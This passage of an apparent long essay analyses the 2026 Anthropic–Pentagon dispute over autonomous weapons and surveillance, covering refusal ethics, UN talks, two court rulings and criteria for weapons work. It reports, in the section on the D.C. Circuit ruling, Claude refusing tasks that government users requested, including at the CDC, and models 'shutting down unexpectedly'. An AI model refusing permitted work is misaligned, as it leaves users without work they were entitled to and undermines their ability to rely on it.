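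Amodei replied that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held up the military's adoption of Claude. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic also stressed that the protections were not based on existing uses, according to SecurityWeek, and a limit on uses nobody has yet tried can't have slowed adoption. Michael was worried about the next war. He recalled in a podcast, reported by Fortune (2026), that after the Maduro raid he asked himself what would happen if a guardrail or a refusal interrupted "the next fight like this one".

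A stronger version of Michael's complaint is that Anthropic's reason for refusing is about performance, but its red line covers a whole category of weapon. Shooting down drones over a base is easier than telling a combatant from a civilian, and a mistake usually does less harm. If reliability is what matters, Anthropic should permit the laser as soon as tests support it, whatever it decides about drones that hunt people. A position that depends on reliability should allow exceptions like the ones Michael described, so they are evidence that Anthropic was not imposing a disguised ban. But he was right that a commander can't plan around permissions given only in conversation. Anthropic could have met much of this objection by writing the exceptions into the contract task by task.

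Some of the disagreement would have remained, because the two sides differed about how risky it was to wait. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes Hegseth's January directive, which held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic weighed those risks the opposite way for fully autonomous weapons. The department can reasonably claim the right to decide what risks its own soldiers run, but it has a weaker claim to decide for nearby civilians, who gain nothing from faster deployment if the weapon mistakes them for targets.

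### Whether it is a promise to build the weapons later

Opponents of autonomous weapons can make the opposite complaint, that Anthropic has announced it will build them once it knows how, and they have good evidence. Amodei wrote that the weapons may prove critical and offered to help with the research, and the company submitted a proposal for a Pentagon drone contest. The reliability objection also weakens as models improve, and Anthropic trains the models. A company that won't sell a product until it is ready has a strong commercial reason to decide that the product is ready.

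Anthropic can answer that "may" is not a promise, and that joint research might show the problem to be harder than hoped. It can add that if it thinks these weapons could defend a democracy, professing a moral objection would mislead the public. These are fair answers to a charge of hypocrisy, but they won't satisfy someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill and who therefore sees Anthropic's position as only a delay.

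The length of the delay probably depends on the oversight condition. A company's engineers can make a model more accurate on their own, but a working system of oversight needs the cooperation of the armed forces and perhaps new law. On Amodei's January reasoning, it also has to restrain the people who command the weapons. If Anthropic ever supplied a fully autonomous weapon based only on its accuracy, these critics would have been right.

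### Who would certify that the conditions hold

Anthropic did not specify a reliability threshold in its February statement, and the court's account of Amodei's emails mentions none. Neither source includes an error rate, a required test or a body to run one. Amodei compared the weapons with "highly trained, professional troops", which suggests a human standard, but he did not say whether a machine would have to match an average soldier or do much better.

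A threshold would be demanding to check. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic would accept at most one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements. If the test engagements are independent and the weapon makes no mistakes in any of them, the testers need enough engagements, n, that a weapon with exactly that error rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000

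The 3,000 engagements would also have to resemble the war in which the weapon will be used, including enemies trying to confuse it. The result would apply to only one model. Anthropic told the court that it cannot update Claude like conventional software and has to train a complete replacement, so each new version would need its own evidence.

Anthropic now in effect decides for itself. Amodei defended this in a CBS interview that Pirate Wires quotes, saying that for now "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line". His engineers probably know Claude's failures best, but they work for the company selling it, and the department was never likely to treat their judgment as binding. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and then said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

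The department already does some of the work that certification would require. Before it approves a new Claude model, it and the cloud providers test the model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those people gave. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. Directive 3000.09 also requires testing and senior review of the weapon itself. But the department is the buyer, and its leaders have said they consider delay the greater danger.

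In a February 28 interview, Amodei argued that Congress should set formal guardrails (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Congress could write a standard that binds both sides, but someone would still have to run the tests and judge the results.

There is a good reason not to name a number early. In his June essay, Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might help produce biological weapons, but it was less clear how best to test for the danger. It may be just as unclear how to test autonomous weapons, and a number chosen in February 2026 could easily have been wrong. That does not explain why Anthropic hasn't proposed a procedure, with a named tester and a rule for what happens when the tester and the company disagree. The joint research might have produced one. Without a procedure, the Pentagon cannot know what would satisfy Anthropic, and if the company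 someday relents, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it did so because the weapons had improved or because the contract had become more attractive.

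## The case for refusing weapons work without exceptions

A company that refused all weapons work would need no procedure for deciding when the weapons were ready, because no test result could change its decision. None of the four large American developers takes this position today. Its defenders are mostly scientists, employees and campaigners, and several of them object to only some weapons work.

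### Norbert Wiener's letter

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the science of control and communication in animals and machines), did military research during the Second World War. After the war, a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), a letter that The Atlantic Monthly published in January 1947, according to *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006).

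Scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously wanted it. Wiener thought they had to reconsider this custom after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because supplying information "is not a necessarily innocent act". In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had put "unlimited powers in the hands of the people" they least trusted to use them, and spreading knowledge about a weapon made its use practically certain. He did not expect to publish any more work that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

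Wiener admitted that his refusal would stop nothing. The paper belonged to the government, and the company could get it from there with some effort, so he was protesting only "pro forma". But he could control his own part in the bombing of defenceless people, and he circulated the letter to make other scientists think about theirs. In *Pure Science*, a column in an American Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

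The weakest part of Wiener's letter is his prediction that guided missiles could serve only "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and would give civilians at home no protection. Armies now also use guided missiles to shoot down bombers, drones and other missiles on their way to cities. A scientist who followed Wiener's reasoning in 1947 would have refused to work on these defensive missiles too. An AI company that refuses weapons work because of how it expects armies to use the weapons takes the same risk, and the uses of a general-purpose model are much harder to predict than those of a missile.

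### The Google employees' letter

Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai on April 27, 2026, to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported more than 600 signatures. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported that the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as senior researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory.

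The signatories wrote that, as people who work on AI, they know "these systems can centralize power" and make mistakes. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (2026) quotes them as saying that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous and unethical uses. Euronews' *Google employees urge CEO to reject 'inhumane' classified military AI use* (2026) reports that they did not want the technology used in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways", which they said included lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance "but extends beyond" these.

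They drew the line at classified work for a practical reason. Classified networks are air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from the internet, so Google cannot monitor what anyone does with its models there. As The Next Web summarised the argument, "trust us" becomes the only guardrail. The demand was therefore broad enough to rule out shortening a classified memo, which is not weapons work, because Google could not tell the memo from a target list. It was also narrower than a refusal of weapons work, since it would not have covered a weapons project on an unclassified network. If someone invented a way to monitor a classified network that Google and the Pentagon both trusted, this reason for refusing would no longer apply.

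Google did not give way, and the next day its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, defended a contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose", according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). Employees had won a similar fight over Project Maven in 2018, but Google has since removed the language about weapons from its AI principles. This history counts against the argument that absolute rules are better because they resist pressure.

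### Dignity

According to the dignity argument, a drone should not choose whom to kill, even if it is more accurate than any soldier. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, accepts a version of this. In an article introducing its position paper of the same title, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it wrote that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes "the moral agency of the users" and the dignity of the people they attack. In August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly appealed for binding rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

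The objection comes from how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape and movement, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile". The ICRC points out that the user cannot know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. So no one considers the particular person who dies and decides that this person may be killed. Better sensors would make the match more accurate, but still no one would make that decision. *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (JURIST, 2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said that anti-personnel weapons of this kind reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

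Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups that campaigns for a treaty, argued at UN talks in March 2026 that responsibility and accountability are possible only with "meaningful human control over weapons systems" (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). It is hard to say who is responsible for a death if nobody chose the victim.

One objection is that older weapons do much the same. A gun crew can shell a wood without seeing who is in it, and few people think the soldiers there suffer a special indignity. A defender can answer that an officer chose that wood at that moment. But a commander who sends a drone into a valley for an hour also makes a choice, if a vaguer one, so the difference seems to be one of degree. Following the argument could also do harm if the drone really is more accurate, since a farmer whom a tired soldier would shoot but the drone would spare has good reason to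 prefer the drone.

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One of its experts told reporters that bans were essential for weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and for weapons that directly target human beings, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to limit the others to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus carrying troops would not qualify, because it is a lawful target only while it carries them and may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The position paper adds limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, confines it to places without civilians, and requires a human supervisor who can intervene and shut it down.

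These limits leave plenty of weapons work open to an AI company. It could build a laser that defends a base against drones. It could also supply software that ranks targets for an officer, because the ICRC's paper does not cover tools that aid human decisions. Nor does the paper cover weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen. The dignity argument therefore supports refusing one kind of weapon absolutely, but it gives little reason to refuse all weapons work.

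Even for that one kind, the ICRC relies mostly on other reasons in its working paper. It argues that weapons aimed at people would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers, that police forces might adopt them, and that armed groups might obtain them. The first of these risks could shrink as the technology improved. Permitting attacks on tanks is harder to reconcile with dignity, because a tank's crew also die after a machine has matched a profile. Limiting autonomous weapons to tanks and warships makes sense as a way to avoid mistakes, but less so if the wrong lies in letting a machine choose to kill anyone at all.

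### The United Nations talks

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The experts' working draft from December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), defined the weapons much as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does.

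According to a UN transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The agreement was limited, however. Turkey said for the record, according to another UN transcript, that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. In August, the ICRC had complained that the draft report did not ban weapons that target people and no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature.

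The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those whose opposition blocked the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference's draft final document gives experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterward whether to make it binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation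 mandate".

A binding rule is therefore unlikely before 2029. Until one exists, an American company that refuses to build weapons that seek out and attack people cannot cite a treaty as its reason. It has to defend the refusal as its own decision, to a government that opposed negotiating such a treaty.

### Integrity

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of the integrity argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to work to support them, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George replies that he opposes such research. The older man says that the work will continue anyway, and that if George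 refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously. He wants George to have the job partly because he is alarmed about this rival.

Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, and they would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong because it treats George as being as responsible for what the rival does as for what he does himself, and requires him to set aside one of his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful. A person who lived like that would no longer act from their own convictions, which is why Williams called the demand an attack on integrity.

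Altman made the older chemist's argument when he said of xAI that someone less scrupulous is ready to do whatever the government wants. Williams's reply, that this fact alone cannot settle what George should do, also applies to OpenAI.

But Williams did not conclude that one should refuse whatever the consequences. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it, but denied that the answer was obvious. He wrote that considerations of integrity do not settle such dilemmas by themselves. They give someone a strong reason to refuse, but saving enough lives can outweigh it. A company in a real emergency might be in Jim's position, and then Williams's argument would not support refusing.

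A company also probably doesn't have integrity in the sense that George does. Google dropped its rule about weapons by rewriting a document, and George could not give up his convictions that way. The argument from integrity applies better to a company's employees. OpenAI's promise not to make anyone support Department of War projects against their will seems to respect their integrity only partly, because an engineer who improves the general-purpose model also improves what the Pentagon receives, whichever projects they decline.

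### Complicity

A supplier who knowingly provides the means for a wrong shares responsibility for it, even though someone else commits it. A Dutch court applied this principle to Frans van Anraat, a businessman who in the 1980s sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make both textiles and mustard gas. In 2005 the court convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he had known that Iraq would make poison gas from the chemical. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

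The moral argument usually applies a lower standard than the court did, one that depends on what a supplier could foresee. A company that sells a model for "warfighting" can foresee that officers will use it to choose targets and that some of those choices will be terrible mistakes, even if it never learns which. It is still responsible if it sells into a network where it cannot see the mistakes, because it knew what kind of mistakes it would not see. The existence of rivals does not remove this responsibility either, just as van Anraat would have been no less guilty if another dealer had been waiting to ship the same chemical. The complicity argument is therefore useful to someone in Wiener's position, who expects the refusal to change nothing.

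But foresight alone would make almost everyone complicit. A truck manufacturer can foresee that an army will drive soldiers to an unjust war. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. The degree depends on factors including how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do, all things considered, so their account does not support refusing weapons work without exceptions.

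Complicity also requires a wrongful act, and shooting down a missile aimed at a block of flats is not wrong. A pacifist, who thinks all killing in war is wrong, can still use the argument against nearly all weapons work. Anyone else has to show that the company cannot separate the justified uses from the unjustified ones. That is plausible when one contract covers everything, because the model that assigns interceptors to incoming drones may also rank houses to bomb. It is much less plausible for a system that can only intercept drones, so a company that relied on the complicity argument would have to allow an exception for such a system.

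### What refusal costs other people

The most serious objection to refusal is that it may leave defenders worse armed. People under bombardment in Ukraine need interceptors that work, and if a company could improve them and won't, those people suffer for it. A pacifist openly accepts that harm, but refusal is harder to justify for a company that believes countries may defend themselves, because it is relying on somebody else to make the weapons it thinks they need.

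Critics say that people who refuse keep their own hands clean while others suffer the consequences. Williams answered this charge in a later essay, "Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence" (1976). Someone who refuses in order to admire their own purity is self-indulgent, but most people who refuse are thinking about the weapon's victims. Their motive answers the charge of vanity but does not reduce the harm done by refusing. George's wife and children, for example, would suffer from his decision along with him.

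A better defence of refusal is the division of labour. A doctor can support her country's army without making shells, because others will make them, and an AI company could say the same about weapons. This defence works only while others can do the job about as well. If the company's model were the only one fast enough to save a city, the company could not leave the work to others.

The remaining objection is that less careful firms will do the work instead. That may or may not be true, but suppose it is, and more bystanders die as a result. Wiener and Williams would both say that the firm that built the weapon and the army that fired it are mainly responsible for those deaths. This is a reasonable account of blame, and it explains why refusing can be honourable even when it achieves nothing. It is less satisfying as a policy for a company that could have prevented some of the deaths by taking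 the contract and testing the weapon properly. To refuse even then, the company has to believe that its own part in the killing matters more than how many people are killed. Many people believe this about murder, but fewer believe it about making an air-defence missile, which a refusal without exceptions also rules out.

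## The case for leaving the decision to law and elected government

A company that refuses weapons work, whether permanently or until the technology improves, relies on its own judgment about which weapons are acceptable. The Pentagon argues that this judgment is not the company's to make. American forces must already obey the laws of war, Congress controls their funding, and voters can replace the president who commands them. When Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk on February 27, 2026, he wrote that the future of the armed forces was for the president and the public to decide, not for "unelected tech executives".

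The argument for the "all lawful uses" clause is that, in a democracy, the people who decide when the country uses force should be people the public can remove. On this view, a contract that forbids a lawful use moves part of that decision to a company, so the company should accept every lawful use and, if it thinks the law is too loose, lobby Congress like everyone else. Michael made the same complaint in the memorandum behind the designation, writing in a passage quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic wanted terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

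If five companies supply models and each has its own list of forbidden uses, the rules for a mission depend on which company's model the unit has, even though no voter chose that arrangement. A company might also forbid uses that would upset the government of a country where it wants to do business, and present the rule as an ethical one.

The argument's doubtful step is the one about contracts. Every supplier's choices limit what an army can do, and nobody accuses a shipyard that builds only ferries of setting naval policy. The Pentagon could reply that the shipyard doesn't restrict where a ferry may sail after selling it. A usage policy does impose that kind of restriction, so the argument depends on how much control the policy gives the seller.

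### Refusing a sale and vetoing an operation

A supplier can decline to sell. It can sell on conditions that both sides write down beforehand, such as no fully autonomous weapons. It can also insist on approving particular missions, or keep a switch that stops the product mid-mission.

The democratic argument is very strong against letting a company switch off a weapon or approve missions. An executive who halts an air-defence system during an attack has made a military decision, and voters cannot remove that executive. The argument has almost no force against a company that declines to sell, unless the government means to conscript its suppliers. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to President Trump, but accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". Thayer objects to a vendor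 keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

Written conditions are harder to judge. A buyer who knows them in advance can go elsewhere, so they are much like a refusal to sell one version of the product. If there is no other supplier, they start to look like policy set by the seller. In mid-February 2026 Claude was still the only model on the classified networks, so Hegseth had some reason to feel that he had no alternative. But he told Anthropic that same month that the department had many other vendors, and by May it had signed up several.

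Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting the strongest kind of control, "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The court record gives this little support. The government pointed to an unnamed Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with a defence software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The record does not show what worried the executive or that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Anthropic also cannot access a deployed model to alter it or shut it down, and the government's lawyers eventually stopped arguing that it could.

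On March 3, Altman took up part of the Pentagon's argument when he told OpenAI's staff that the company does not control how the Pentagon uses its technology in operations and that employees have no say in operational decisions, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026). He also said that OpenAI's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In his view, a company may set general limits before it signs but should then leave individual operations to the military. Amodei had said nearly the same on February 26, when he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions" and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The two chief executives and Hegseth therefore agreed, at least on paper, that the military runs operations, but they disagreed about whether a supplier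 may write general limits into the contract.

### The atomic bomb comparison

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) defends the government's side with a thought experiment in which a private company has built the atomic bomb in 1945. President Truman wants to buy the company's two bombs to avoid invading Japan. The company offers a demonstration over empty water. It will ship a bomb only with a kill switch that disarms the weapon near a population centre, but it keeps its own arsenal, on which it can disable the switch.

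Torenberg admits that the right response is not obvious, and that the American government won't always be the most responsible owner of a new technology. But he thinks that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, somebody will control a superweapon, and anyone who doesn't want the government to control it has to explain who deserves that power instead.

a16z, the venture capital firm that published the essay, has invested in OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril, so it has a financial interest in AI companies supplying the military freely. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the thought experiment shows why a private monopoly on a decisive weapon would be alarming. But it fits the events of 2026 less well, since Anthropic had no kill switch and no monopoly that could last.

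The atomic bomb comparison also justifies more than the Pentagon asked for. If a frontier model is like an atomic bomb, an "all lawful uses" clause is a weak safeguard, because the company would still have the weapon after signing. The natural conclusion is public ownership or strict licensing, and either would need Congress. The example also shows that who should decide is a separate question from what they should decide. A lawful government chose to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and people still argue about whether the company's condition in the story, that the bombs not be used on cities, would have been right.

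### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and each designation led to a separate lawsuit. Both laws require a written finding that excluding the company is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 effort to protect military systems from attack through global suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
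| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What an exclusion covers | Sensitive national security systems | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Warning | Notice to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which can wait if the need is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
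| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by 2 to 1 |

The most important difference is that the older law refers to "an adversary", while the 2018 law refers to "any person". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger under the older law as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". An American company that openly argues about a contract does not fit easily on that list, but the 2018 law does not require an adversary.

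### The ruling against the Pentagon

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that three government actions were unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment: the § 3252 designation, Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's order that no military contractor do any business with the company.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and Lin found that it couldn't. Anthropic's two limits had been in force for two years, during which the department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the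 quarrel became public, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Three days before that announcement, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. Lin thought it inconsistent to treat the same company as both an essential supplier and a likely saboteur.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, that it should have had a chance to respond first, and that the law did not let Hegseth order contractors to boycott the company.

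But Lin accepted the central point of the Pentagon's case, that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It may drop Claude because Anthropic won't sign, but it may not use powers meant for saboteurs to punish a company for arguing in public. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. That refusal is awkward for the argument that companies should trust officials because the law binds them.

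### The ruling for the Pentagon

In the same dispute, the appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. The United States was fighting Iran, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having a court manage how the department obtains AI in wartime.

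In September, Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion upheld the designation. He reasoned that Claude itself may decline a task because Anthropic trains values into it. Such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A later dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation left the department unsure that it would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. He rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He also thought that prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards gave the company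 due process.

A commander has to know before a battle whether the software will work. If a model that assigns interceptors might refuse to continue halfway through an attack, the military should not rely on it. This part of the Pentagon's case is hard to dispute. It is stronger than the argument about elected officials because it would hold even if the supplier's values were admirable.

It is less clear that the facts supported excluding Anthropic in particular. Claude's best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Katsas's reasoning could therefore apply to any supplier whose model has trained refusals. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing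 to sign the clause.

The judges' worry about unpredictability also supports Anthropic's refusal to let its model choose and attack targets by itself, one of the two uses it had refused. At the hearing in May, Katsas said "The model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If they are right, the military has good reason not to use such a model that way.

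Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk, but that would be a reason to join the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not". Whitford (2026) reported that at the May hearing she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach".

Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, had also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. They had long experience of civilian control over the military. The only outside brief for the government came from Thayer. This imbalance doesn't resolve the legal question, but it suggests that people can believe firmly in civilian control without thinking that it required this designation.

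On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it probably would. Morse bases this on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with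 the executive.

Neither court held that a supplier has to accept all lawful uses, and both left the department free to buy from someone else. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusal much more expensive, because an excluded company also loses the contractors who would have used its product in their work for the department. Anthropic puts its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars. A smaller company might sign a clause it thought dangerous to avoid that risk, so its signature would be little evidence that the clause was wise.

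### Objections to relying on the law

One objection is that law lags behind the technology. Anthropic told the department that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The rules on autonomous weapons are loose too, since Directive 3000.09 bans no category of them. Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that legislators should fill gaps in the law, and that a company that fills them is imposing its own preferences. That reply is persuasive where legislators have considered a question and decided not to act, but much weaker where a capability is a few months old and nobody has voted on it. In the latter case, a contractual limit works as a stopgap, since it covers only one company's product and the parties can drop it once Congress has acted.

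The department can also rewrite some of the rules it promises to follow. A company that accepted all lawful uses in January 2026 would have seen Trump order an update of Directive 3000.09 in June. The reply is that voters elect presidents partly to change policy, and that no directive can override a statute or the laws of war. But those higher rules leave a lot open, so much of what "lawful" means for autonomous weapons depends on the customer. A supplier could ask to be bound only by the rules in force when it signed, but it would then be holding the department to a limit the law no longer required, which is what the Pentagon objects to.

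Officials may also break the law. An "all lawful uses" clause doesn't permit unlawful uses, but the company has to find out about them, and Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude to do. Lin's ruling supports both sides of the argument, because it found that senior officials had acted illegally and also showed that a court could stop them. Her first, temporary order came within a month of Hegseth's announcement. But Anthropic had good lawyers, and the officials had posted much of the evidence on social media. If an autonomous weapon killed a farmer overseas by mistake, the farmer's family would have to sue over a classified operation, and American courts seldom let such cases go far.

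Defenders of the Pentagon's view can point to other checks, including inspectors general, congressional committees and soldiers' duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. That duty is one of the oldest protections against a government that misuses its army, but it does not apply when a weapon selects and attacks targets with no soldier taking part. The case for trusting the existing system is therefore weakest for the weapons that Anthropic would not power.

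### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 added notification of waivers from the directive's senior review. None of these provisions bans a weapon, requires a person to approve each attack, or deals with the limits an AI company may put on its product. The two laws in Anthropic's lawsuits don't settle what limits a company may set either, because Congress wrote them to deal with sabotage and manipulation.

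The Arms Control Association reported in 2026 that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The rules have no legal force unless both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Trump's administration demanded the "any lawful use" terms, so he might veto a bill that narrowed them significantly.

The Pentagon's appeal to elected government is most convincing when legislators have debated a weapon and voted on it. It is currently weaker for fully autonomous weapons, because legislators have largely left those rules to the department. For these weapons, a company that accepts all lawful uses is therefore mostly accepting its customer's own policy. If legislators instead passed a statute requiring human approval for attacks on people, it would apply whichever company's model the military used, and Anthropic would have much less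 reason to put the same limit in a contract.

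## Criteria for acceptable participation, applied to one drone contest

Until Congress passes such a statute, a company considering weapons work has to choose its own criteria for taking part. The companies, the Pentagon and their critics have proposed eight, and each is useful only if outsiders can tell whether a company has met it.

1. No better alternative. Altman set this condition at Vanderbilt, and it is a looser relative of Walzer's supreme emergency. The evidence would be a written comparison, made before the work starts, showing that existing systems and milder kinds of help cannot deal with a specific threat.
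2. A legitimate and accountable customer. Altman wanted to help armed forces that obey the law, and Amodei wanted to help democracies. The best evidence is how the customer handles its own mistakes, such as whether it investigates civilian deaths and lets legislators see the findings.
3. A defensive purpose. OpenAI adopted this limit in December 2024, when it agreed to work on counter-drone systems with Anduril. Employees asked whether the technology could stay purely defensive for good, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which notes that Anduril also makes armed drones. A physical restriction would be good evidence, such as an interceptor that cannot attack anything on the ground. A promise about how the customer will use the software is much weaker.
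4. A narrow technical role. Some defence officials want generative AI to translate orders for drones but not to control how the drones behave, as Manson, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, reported. Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity gives an ethical reason for this, since a smaller contribution to a wrong usually carries less blame. To show that it had kept to its role, a company could give the model a fixed list of permitted commands, none of which releases a weapon, and keep logs of every command sent.
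5. Human control over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots asks for "meaningful human control", and Directive 3000.09 asks for appropriate human judgment. Testers could plant bad targets in a realistic trial and count how many the operators reject in the time they have.
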